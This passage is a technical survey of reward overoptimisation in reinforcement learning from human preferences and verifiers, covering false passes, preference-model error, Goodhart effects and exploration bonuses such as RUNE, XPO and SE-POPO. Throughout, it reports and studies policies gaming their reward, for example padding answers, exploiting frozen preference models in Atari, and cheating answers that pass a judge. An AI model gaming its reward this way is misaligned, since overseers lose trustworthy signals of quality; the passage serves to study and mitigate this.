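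*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that false passes can come to dominate even without a novelty bonus. Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of those passes that are wrong, so true accuracy is p(1 − q). Training on the checker's reward raises p. It also raises q if the changes that make right answers more likely relative to rejected ones make false passes even more likely. Accuracy falls when the loss from a rising q outweighs the gain from a rising p.

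They also prove that nothing in the training record can reveal the problem. The record contains the questions, the answers, the checker's verdicts and everything computed from them. It would look the same if every passed answer were right, because training uses only the verdicts, not whether the answers are really right. For the same reason, no rule that adjusts training from this record alone, including any rule for adjusting λ, can guarantee fewer false passes without sometimes making right answers rarer. Auditing some of the passed answers to establish whether they are really right does help. In their experiments, a correction based on partial audits reduced false passes and raised accuracy.

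An imperfect gate can still be useful, depending on which mistakes it lets through. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) combines novelty with a majority vote among the model's own answers instead of a checker. The vote's accuracy kept improving past the point where it levelled off in TTRL, an earlier method that also trains on majority votes. A vote can pass only one final answer per question, so it would reject scattered mistakes like the five in the example, but it would still pass a mistake that most of the answers share.

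Using a separate explorer doesn't protect the student from the judge's errors. If ExpDis used the judge in the example, answers that the judge wrongly passed would get through the filter, and the student would learn to imitate them even though it never receives a novelty bonus. Keeping the shortest answer to each problem would make this worse wherever cheating takes less text than solving the problem. The student's own training would then reward those answers again.

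But separation makes it easier to audit the explorer's answers before the student trains on them. In the single-round version, an explorer writes 12,800 answers, and at most 500 of them reach the student. People, or a slower and more careful checker, could examine 500 answers but not all 12,800. An audit helps only if it uses information that the original judge didn't have.

A preference model's scores have no natural pass mark, so a designer who uses a gate also has to choose the threshold for success. Some methods multiply quality by diversity instead. The cap in Curiosity-Driven Exploration depends on the reward's distance from zero, which is an arbitrary point on a preference model's scale. With κ = 3, an answer that scores 3 can earn a bonus of up to λ. Subtracting 3 from every score would leave the same answer with no bonus.

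## What changes when the task reward is a learned preference model

A preference model's score is a guess when an answer is unlike any that people have compared. Training on that score makes high-scoring answers more likely, even when they score high only because the guess is wrong.

### Why high scores contain error

Let V be an answer's true value and E the preference model's error, so that the score is S = V + E. Suppose V and E are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. Among answers with a score of s, the average true value is then

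s·Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E))

If true quality and the preference model's error have equal variances, then on average half of a high score is error. The errors average zero over all answers, but they average above zero over the answers a policy learns to choose, because the policy favors high scores and positive errors raise scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton give this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that it can't fully explain their results. Under the formula, a higher score always goes with a higher true value, though the increase is smaller than the score suggests. In their experiments, the true value eventually fell.

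It can fall if the preference model makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's answers are familiar, with an error variance of 0.25, and 10% are unfamiliar, with an error variance of 4. In both groups the true value has a variance of 1 and the errors average zero.

| Score | Share of answers with this score that are unfamiliar | Mean true value of answers with this score |
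|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 16% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 45% | 1.59 |
| 4 | 87% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.03 |

Familiar answers that score 4 have an average true value of 3.2, but hardly any familiar answers score that high. Most answers that score 4 are unfamiliar ones with large scoring errors, and their true value averages 0.8.

With a novelty bonus, unfamiliar answers become the majority at a lower total reward. If every unfamiliar answer gets an extra 1 point, 58% of the answers with a total reward of 3 are unfamiliar, and the mean true value at that total is 1.25 instead of 1.59.

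Gao and colleagues also attribute the fall mainly to answers that leave the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the preference model may keep scoring longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep adding text after the extra length has stopped helping. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM* (2024), found a related sign in their preference model, which compresses each answer into a numerical summary that keeps mainly what helps to predict preferences. When a policy over-optimised, many of its answers became outliers among these summaries. The pattern did not appear in a preference model without the compression, so it is only suggestive evidence about where errors lie.

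### How true value rises and falls

Measuring true value throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold" preference model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true value. They trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the scores from both that model and the gold model.

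They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. (They are α and β in the paper, but β here is the KL coefficient.) Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·d.

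With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, for example, the true value of a policy trained by reinforcement learning peaks at d = 7.4, a divergence of 55 nats, with a gain of 1.5. By d = 20, or 403 nats, the gain has fallen to zero. Lowering b to 0.15 moves the peak to 403 nats and raises the peak gain to 3. In the experiments, larger preference models had a smaller b and about the same a, so true value peaked higher and at a greater divergence.

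Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can differ from the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a preference score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with scores of 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and the experiments measure how far the preference model departs from the gold model, not from people's judgments.

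In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the popular KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Later tests of the curves

Later papers report similar rises and falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same pattern for fixed preference models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate preference model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as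 the formula, so a good fit may not require the logarithm.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they argue, the achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K)

The useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so doubling M adds only about 0.7 nats. When the divergence limit K is below log M, more data doesn't help because the limit prevents the policy from using it. Raising K above log M lets the policy change further, but the data provides no information about how it should change.

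The experiments testing this used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest preference model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to separate it from √log M, though √log M fit better for the larger models. Under either fit, the best gold score rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed reference policy and did not train a new one.

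The theory treats the true values of different answers as independent, so an answer that has never appeared in a comparison has only an average expected value. A novelty bonus that moves probability onto such answers therefore uses up divergence and gains nothing until someone compares them. Real preference models generalise from one answer to similar ones, so they provide some information about novel answers, but they generalise least well to the most novel ones.

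### When a small divergence is no protection

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results from an imperfect score. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns.

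They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has a mean score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To build it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of answers scoring above t to 1/t. Those answers score at least t, so they add about 1 or more to the mean score, whatever t is. If p(t) is their probability under the reference policy, the divergence is roughly

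(1/t)·log[(1/t)/p(t)]

Suppose p(t) = 1/t³. At t = 100, the policy makes a one-in-a-million event happen once in a hundred answers, for a penalty of 0.09 nats. At t = 10,000, it makes a one-in-a-trillion event happen once in ten thousand answers, and the penalty falls to 0.002 nats even though the gain in score does not shrink. With a light tail such as p(t) = exp(−t), the penalty would stay close to 1 nat at both thresholds.

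Such a policy is nearly identical to the reference policy, so its true value can hardly be higher unless true value is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail. They construct an error that is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but affects only middling answers, so the highest scores go to middling answers. They suspect that some dependence of this sort explains the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves.

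To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open preference models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. Writing the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would increase a policy's KL divergence by 13 nats and raise its mean score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out others that the model overrates more.

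The KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not how wrong the preference model's score can be where it changes. Training rarely finds the worst errors, because a policy learns from answers it has sampled and will practically never sample an answer with a probability of one in a trillion. A novelty bonus weakens this accidental protection by making rare answers more common.

The theorem also applies to the total reward, including the bonus. If the bonus is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous total reward by occasionally producing a bizarre answer, while barely increasing the KL penalty. The squared prediction error in RND has no upper limit, so a cap on the bonus, like the one in Never Give Up, is a sensible precaution.

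### A weight without fixed units

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores. For a language model, the comparisons are usually between two answers to the same prompt x, so each prompt has its own arbitrary offset, c(x). A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily a better answer to its prompt than a piece of code that scores 1 is to its own.

These offsets cancel when a policy chooses between a familiar and a novel answer to the same prompt, but they can still distort λ if the designer normalises scores across prompts. Suppose the scores for each prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the offsets have a standard deviation of 2. The pooled scores then have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. Dividing by this shrinks a one-point gap between two answers to 0.45 points, so the novelty bonus counts for 2.24 times as much as the designer intended.

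The spread of the scores is a bigger problem, because it changes whenever engineers retrain the preference model. Noisier comparisons bring the scores closer together, so a fixed λ gives the novelty reward more influence. With λ at 0.5, a novelty bonus that equaled half the gap between a decent answer and a poor one may equal the whole gap after retraining.

Normalising after each retraining doesn't fully solve this. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) call the scale of their preference model "arbitrary". Every 100,000 steps they rescaled its output over the clips that annotators had compared, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which they chose by trial. They used no novelty bonus, but this rescaling would change the relative weight of one. As the agent learns, the clips cover a wider range of skill. If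 the standard deviation of the raw output doubles, the same improvement in play earns half as much reward as before, so a novelty bonus with a fixed λ counts for twice as much relative to that improvement.

The usual weighted sum, as in the survey by Yu and colleagues, relies on both rewards having stable scales. With a preference model, the designer has to provide that stability. One option is to keep a fixed set of answer pairs, measure the average score gap within pairs after each retraining, and rescale λ in proportion. Another is to interpret the bonus in terms of preference odds. If the scores are well calibrated, a bonus of 0.5 treats a novel answer as equal to a familiar one that judges would prefer to it 62% of the time. This interpretation is least reliable for novel answers, because calibration is mostly untested on them.

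### The best policy with a bonus

How far a bonus moves a policy depends on the KL coefficient β as well as on λ. For a single prompt, let r(y) be the preference score of answer y and b(y) its novelty bonus. The policy maximises

Σ π(y)·[r(y) + λ·b(y)] − β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must make no difference, so the derivative with respect to π(y) has to be the same for every answer:

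r(y) + λ·b(y) − β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp[(r(y) + λ·b(y))/β]

Without the bonus, this is the exponentially tilted policy that Aouad and colleagues used in some of their tests. A bonus of 1 multiplies the odds of a novel answer against a familiar one by exp(λ/β). With λ = 0.5, that factor is 2.7 when β = 0.5 and about 22,000 when β = 0.05, the value in the earlier summarisation example. The same weight can therefore have a mild or overwhelming effect depending on β, which the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

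The formula holds the bonus fixed, so it describes a moment in training before novel answers have become familiar. The result does not include c(x) because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged once they are rescaled to sum to 1.

### Three answers

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and β = 0.5.

| Answer | Reference probability | True value | Score | Novelty bonus |
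|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | −1 | 1.3 | 1 |

A is the usual answer, and the preference model scores it correctly. B is unusual and better than its score. C is unusual and bad, but the model gives it the highest score of the three. At λ = 0.5, the three weights before rescaling are

A: 0.90·exp(1/0.5) = 6.65

B: 0.05·exp(1.7/0.5) = 1.50

C: 0.05·exp(1.8/0.5) = 1.83

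They add up to 9.98, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.15 and 0.18. The same calculation gives the other rows below. In the last row, people have compared B and C with the other answers, the retrained model scores all three correctly, and the bonus is gone.

| Setting | A | B | C | Mean score | Mean true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
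| λ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| λ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Scores corrected, λ = 0 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.09 |

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mean score rises and the true value falls. Someone who watched only the score would conclude that the bonus was helping, and the methods that tune λ by measured return would keep λ high. Even without a bonus, training slightly lowers the true value from the reference policy's 0.925.

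The last column shows that the novelty bonus uses up part of the allowed departure from the reference policy, leaving less for quality. If the designer adjusted β, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does, to hold the divergence at 0.20 nats, β would be about 0.17 with no bonus, 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and 0.83 at λ = 1. A higher β makes the policy less sensitive to differences in score.

If the preference model is frozen, exploring B and C brings no benefit. The novelty bonus fades as they become familiar, and the KL penalty can then pull the policy back to the first row. The model still scores C highest, and nobody has learned that B is the best answer.

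If the preference model is refreshed, the benefit of the novelty bonus can outweigh the loss in answer quality during exploration. If annotators are shown random pairs of the policy's answers, they compare B with C in 1.2% of pairs at λ = 0 and in 16% at λ = 1. Once the model scores the answers correctly, the policy's true value is 1.06, which is 0.20 higher than that of the policy trained without a bonus. However, the policy with λ = 1 gave answers worth 0.37 less on average while it was exploring. This loss matters if users received those answers, but hardly matters if only annotators did.

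The advantage is smaller than it looks, because a policy without a bonus also produces B and C occasionally. With reference probabilities of 5%, annotators would soon see both. The bonus is worth using when the unusual answers are so rare that annotators would otherwise never see them.

### Frozen and refreshed models in practice

Early experiments with games and simulated robots showed the importance of updating the preference model during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the model captured only part of the true reward, because the agent soon reached situations that the comparisons hadn't covered. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence.

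Ibarz and colleagues ran a more direct test on nine Atari games by freezing the preference models from their most successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a model that was still learning, even though a fully trained model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed because the agents had learned to exploit errors in the frozen models. When the model was updated during training, annotators could mark down such behaviour once it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen models.

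Those three games are also the ones Ibarz and colleagues had picked because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress, whether or not the preference model was refreshed. An agent that moves at random produces clips that all look equally aimless, so the model learns little from comparisons between them. Ibarz and colleagues solved this problem with human demonstrations, but it is also the best argument for a novelty bonus during data collection, since people can only judge behavior that the agent has produced.

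The same paper reports a problem with mixing exploration into the preferences. Human annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The preference model learned to reward that behaviour for its own sake, and the agent got stuck repeating it to no purpose. A count-based bonus would have faded with repetition, but an exploration reward learned by the preference model stays until new comparisons remove it.

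For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). They ran four rounds of training, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared the answers, and they trained a new preference model on those comparisons. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the preference models had 70 million, which is tiny by current standards. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, which left the policy free to move far from its reference policy.

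In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference policy kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, and the gap between the two scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

This is less than Gao and colleagues' formula would predict. If a and b stay the same in each round and the distances add across rounds, k rounds multiply both the distance to the peak and the gain there by k. Wolf and colleagues' best design broke the second assumption by resetting the policy to the reference policy at the start of every round. In their worst design, the policy continued from where the previous round ended.

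These results bear on how to use a novelty bonus, although none of the runs had one. The preference model worked best when it trained on the comparisons from all rounds, so labels collected because of a bonus in one round would remain useful later. Restarting the policy would let it drop odd habits it picked up while exploring. Keeping the comparisons but not the exploring policy resembles the methods that give the bonus to a separate explorer.

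Even a preference model that is refreshed regularly stays fixed between refreshes. In every round, the mismatch between its scores and the gold scores grew again once the policy had moved well beyond the answers in the latest comparisons. A large λ makes the policy move that far sooner. The safe weight therefore depends on how often new comparisons arrive, and a weight that works with daily labelling may be far too large with monthly labelling. It also helps if the bonus favours answers that the preference model would learn from if they were compared, rather than any unusual answer.

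### Can a bonus prevent exploitation?

Arguably, a novelty bonus can instead protect against over-optimisation. A policy trained on a flawed preference model tends to settle on one kind of answer that the model overrates and repeat it. If the bonus shrinks with repetition, that answer earns less total reward and the policy keeps trying others, some of which may be good.

The three-answer example partly supports this. At λ = 1, the policy had a divergence of 0.69 nats and a true value of 0.50. Without a bonus, lowering β to about 0.11 gives the same divergence, but the policy then gives answer C 40% of the time and B only 16%, and its true value is 0.28. The policy with the bonus does better at equal divergence because it gets the same bonus for B as for C, and so concentrates less on the answer with the inflated score. This doesn't contradict the earlier table, which held β fixed instead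 of the divergence.

The benefit depends on B being good. If B's true value were also −1, the policy would average −0.15 with the bonus and −0.11 without it. Spreading out helps if the other novel answers are mostly better than the exploited one, which there is no general reason to expect. If the preference model makes its largest errors on unfamiliar answers, a novelty bonus that moves the policy away from exploiting one error is likely to lead it to exploit another.

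A policy can also exploit the same flaw in the preference model with many different answers. If the model overrates length, the policy can pad every answer with different words. These answers score as new on most novelty measures, so the policy gets both the novelty bonus and the inflated preference score. Correcting for a flaw by hand does not necessarily solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

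Experiments indirectly support keeping some variety. In Wolf and colleagues' runs, policies that continued from one round to the next lost entropy, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the preference model had improved by then. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the entropy bonus for their simulated robots because an agent may explore too little when its reward keeps changing. But entropy isn't novelty, and restarting from the reference policy avoided the problem in Wolf and colleagues' experiments without any bonus. A direct test would train policies with and without a novelty bonus on the same frozen preference model and compare their true value at the same KL divergence. Comparing them at the same β would confuse the effect of novelty with that of moving further from the reference policy.

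## Paying the policy to explore where preferences are uncertain

A novelty bonus rewards the policy for reaching states it hasn't visited, and people can then compare what it does there. But a comparison is only useful if the preference model couldn't have predicted the answer, and the model may be able to predict it even in a new state.

Suppose people are training a robot arm to close a door. The arm can wave about in the corner of the room in endless new ways, but everyone would call all of them failures, so comparing more of them would barely improve the preference model. The arm has also closed the door thousands of times, sometimes gently and sometimes with a slam. Neither behavior is new, but nobody has compared the two, so the preference model has no basis for ranking them, and a few comparisons would settle which one people prefer.

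Three preference models trained on the same comparisons might score these behaviours as follows.

| Behaviour | Times the agent has done it | Three scores | Count bonus, 1/√n | Standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new way of waving | 1 | −0.9, −0.9, −0.8 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Slamming the door | 2,500 | 0.8, 0.1, −0.6 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

A count bonus favours waving, while a bonus for disagreement between the preference models favours slamming. The count bonus shrinks whenever the agent repeats a behaviour, whether or not anyone judges it. The disagreement bonus shrinks only when the models are trained on new comparisons, so if they are frozen, the agent can collect it forever, just as it could collect a novelty bonus by watching a television that shows random pictures.

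Being unsure how people would judge something is also different from people disagreeing about it. If judges split evenly between gentle closing and slamming, the models will learn to score the two equally. The standard error of the estimated score gap is then 2/√n after n comparisons, which is 1 point after 4 comparisons and 0.2 after 100. After 100 comparisons, the next judge's choice is still as unpredictable as the first judge's, but it adds little information about the gap.

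### RUNE: a bonus for disagreement

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a bonus called RUNE from this kind of disagreement. They train three preference models on the same comparisons, with different random starting weights and different random batches. The agent's reward is

r = mean of the scores + λₜ·(standard deviation of the scores)

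with λₜ = 0.05·(1 − ρ)ᵗ, where t counts training steps. They tried decay rates ρ of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which halve the weight about every 700, 7,000 and 70,000 steps.

RUNE needs a decaying weight more than a count bonus does, because a count bonus fades on its own. In the experiments with small budgets, the comparisons ran out partway through training. After that, the preference models no longer changed, so their disagreement stopped shrinking, and only the falling weight λ could reduce the agent's incentive to seek it.

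Liang and colleagues mostly tested RUNE as an addition to PEBBLE, the algorithm that starts by maximising state entropy. Once PEBBLE begins to train on preference scores, it rescores all its stored experience whenever it updates the preference models. RUNE recomputes the bonus at the same time, so old experience doesn't keep a bonus for uncertainty that newer comparisons have removed.

The arbitrary zero point of preference scores is a problem here too. Two models could predict every choice identically and still differ by 5 points on every clip, which would look like strong disagreement. Liang and colleagues keep each model's output between −1 and 1, which limits this false disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

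The tasks came from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. A program replaced the human judge and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Each PEBBLE task had two comparison budgets, and the table gives final success rates for the smaller one, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE (%) | PEBBLE with RUNE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 80 | 100 |
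| Close a window | 500 | 86 | 99 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90 | 100 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64 | 80 |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94 | 99 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80 | 90 |

The larger budgets were twice the smaller ones. Across the 12 combinations of task and budget, the average success rate was 86% without RUNE and 96% with it. Some of the gains may be due to a single run. PEBBLE's 80% success rate on closing a door has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

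RUNE also learned faster than three bonuses for state novelty, which were based on state entropy, prediction error and disagreement between models of the environment's dynamics. Those three sped up PEBBLE too. Liang and colleagues tuned the decay rate for every method but gave them all the same starting weight, λ = 0.05, even though the bonuses come in different units. Part of RUNE's lead could therefore come from a starting weight that happened to suit it better.

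On the door-opening task, the preference models trained with RUNE ended up closer to the true reward than those trained without it. A bonus for preference uncertainty should bring this benefit, since the agent shows the judge clips that the models can't yet score.

### Optimistic scores for language models

Keeping several large preference models is expensive, and confidence intervals for large neural networks are hard to construct. Three papers from May 2024 avoid measuring uncertainty at all. They are Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO), Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM), and Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO). SELM and VPO state the shared idea directly, and XPO reaches a similar result by another route. When they fit scores to the comparisons, they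 favour scores under which some policy could do very well:

minimise over r: L(r) − κ·V(r)

L(r) is the usual loss, which is low when the scores explain people's choices. V(r) is the best that any policy could achieve if the scores were right:

V(r) = max over π of [average of r under π − β·KL(π, π_ref)]

The policy then trains on the selected scores and does well if they are accurate. If some are too high, the policy produces the overrated answers, people compare them with others, and the next fit corrects the scores. This works only if people keep providing new comparisons, so for a fixed dataset Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the second term.

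The weight κ sets how much fit to the comparisons to give up for optimism. The objective favors scores that raise V by one point as long as they lower the log-likelihood of the comparisons by less than κ. κ therefore differs from λ, which multiplies a bonus in the reward itself.

A small case shows how κ acts. Answer B has won half of its n comparisons with answer A, and A's score is fixed at 0. Without optimism, B's score would be 0 too. With it, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives B a score of about

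4κ·π(B)/n

where π(B) is the probability that the best policy gives to B. At κ = 10 and π(B) = 0.25, B's score is 0.1 too high after 100 comparisons. At a fixed κ the excess shrinks as 1/n, faster than the c/√n of a confidence margin. The theory behind XPO and VPO makes up for this by setting κ roughly in proportion to the square root of the planned number of comparisons. For 400 comparisons instead of 100, κ would double and the excess would be 0.05, half as large, as with a margin of c/√n.

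In practice, none of the three methods needs a separate preference model. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), in reverse. Any policy then implies a set of scores:

r(x,y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

Each prompt's offset c(x) cancels in a comparison, so DPO can fit the policy to the comparisons directly. XPO and SELM then minimise

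DPO loss + κβ·(average of log π(ỹ))

where the ỹ are answers that the reference policy wrote. The second term makes those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. It's a blunt instrument, because it pushes the policy away from typical answers without checking whether people's judgement of the alternatives is in doubt.

The measured gains are small. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers, XPO reached a win rate of 29.4%, against 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. They warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so this difference could be noise. SELM improved on its baselines with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. After three rounds, VPO had a win rate of 22.15%, compared with 22.19% for plain DPO. In a summarisation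 test, VPO beat DPO more clearly at a weight of 0.1 than at 0.01, though its win rate also fluctuated more during training.

### Why chance can take too long

The argument for a bonus is stronger in theory. A policy that always gives an answer of reference probability p incurs a KL penalty of β·log(1/p). If p = exp(−c/β), the penalty is c points, however small β is, so the policy should switch to that answer if it is better by more than c points. But a policy that still behaves like the reference policy needs about 1/p = exp(c/β) samples to produce the answer once, and until then we can't learn from comparisons how good it is.

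Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for online DPO, which collects comparisons of its own answers but has no exploration bonus. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy over just two possible answers that makes online DPO likely to get stuck. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β falls, every policy the algorithm produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 of a point below the best.

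| β | Rounds for which online DPO can stay stuck |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.01 | about 134,000 |
| 0.005 | about 36 billion |

At β = 0.05, the value in the earlier summarisation example, the theorem rules out almost nothing. The theorem matters when the penalty is so weak that very rare answers become worth finding.

Xie and colleagues prove a guarantee for XPO that has no factor exponential in 1/β. The number of comparisons it needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and in proportion to coverability, which measures how well one ideally chosen mix of answers could represent what every candidate policy might write. With two possible answers, coverability is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives the better one. The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of XPO's objective, which is hard because the optimism term makes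 the objective non-convex. VPO's guarantee covers scores that are linear in fixed features and still contains a factor exponential in 1/β.

### Lopsided comparisons

XPO's guarantee has another exponential factor, in the reward range R, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, an answer that is 5 points better than its opponent wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one that is 7 points better wins 99.9%. Telling these two answers apart by their win rates against the same weak opponent takes many comparisons, although the second would beat the first 88% of the time in direct comparisons. Estimating a score gap to within a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 comparisons for a true gap of 0, about 3,800 for a gap of 5, and about 550,000 for a gap of 10.

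XPO always compares the current policy's answer with one from the reference policy, so its comparisons become more lopsided as the policy improves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, propose a method called SE-POPO that keeps the contests closer. It changes two things:

- The bonus is the predicted rate at which the policy beats its opponent, instead of V. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the method doesn't chase differences in score that hardly affect who wins.
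- The opponent improves. Training runs in about R stages, and the policy from each stage becomes the opponent in the next. Even against a weak opponent, a stage can find a policy that is better by a constant amount, so after enough stages the opponent is nearly as good as the best policy.

Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons then grows as R⁷ instead of exponentially. XPO's bound contains a factor of exp(4R). At R = 5, these factors are about 78,000 and 485 million, though both bounds also contain other terms. The main proof assumes that the probability of one answer beating another is linear in fixed features, and that β shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

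The two papers disagree about where the second answer in each pair should come from. Xie and colleagues argue that taking both answers from the current policy can stop XPO from exploring when β is small. Chen and colleagues tested DPO both ways and found that, after three rounds, the policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both answers came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. SE-POPO compromises by using an opponent that stays fixed within a stage and improves between stages.

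Chen and colleagues ran SE-POPO without part of its win-rate bonus, because computing that part would have required slow sampling during training. The remaining part makes the opponent's answers less likely, much as XPO does with the reference policy's answers. On new prompts from the training distribution, SE-POPO's win rate over the starting model was 73.3%, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, SE-POPO scored 40.1%, XPO 38.2% and DPO 36.1%. The models trained with SE-POPO and XPO also gave slightly longer answers than the DPO model, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages length. That would be a drawback for an exploration method, because preference models tend to score long answers too highly.

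### A bonus that cancels itself

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the usual bonus, V(r), doesn't produce optimism at all. For the KL penalty, their argument runs as follows:

1. An optimistic bonus should push hardest towards answers that earlier policies rarely gave. Li and colleagues use the reference policy to stand in for the earlier ones.
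2. Under a KL penalty, the maximum in V(r) has an exact solution, V(r) = β·log Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).
3. Every policy corresponds to a set of scores, r(y) = β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so V can be written in terms of the policy.
4. With those scores, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and V = β·log Σ π_ref(y)·[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = β·log Σ π(y) = β·log 1 = 0.
5. The bonus is therefore zero for every policy. The objective reduces to the plain DPO loss, and the set of best policies is the same with the bonus as without it.

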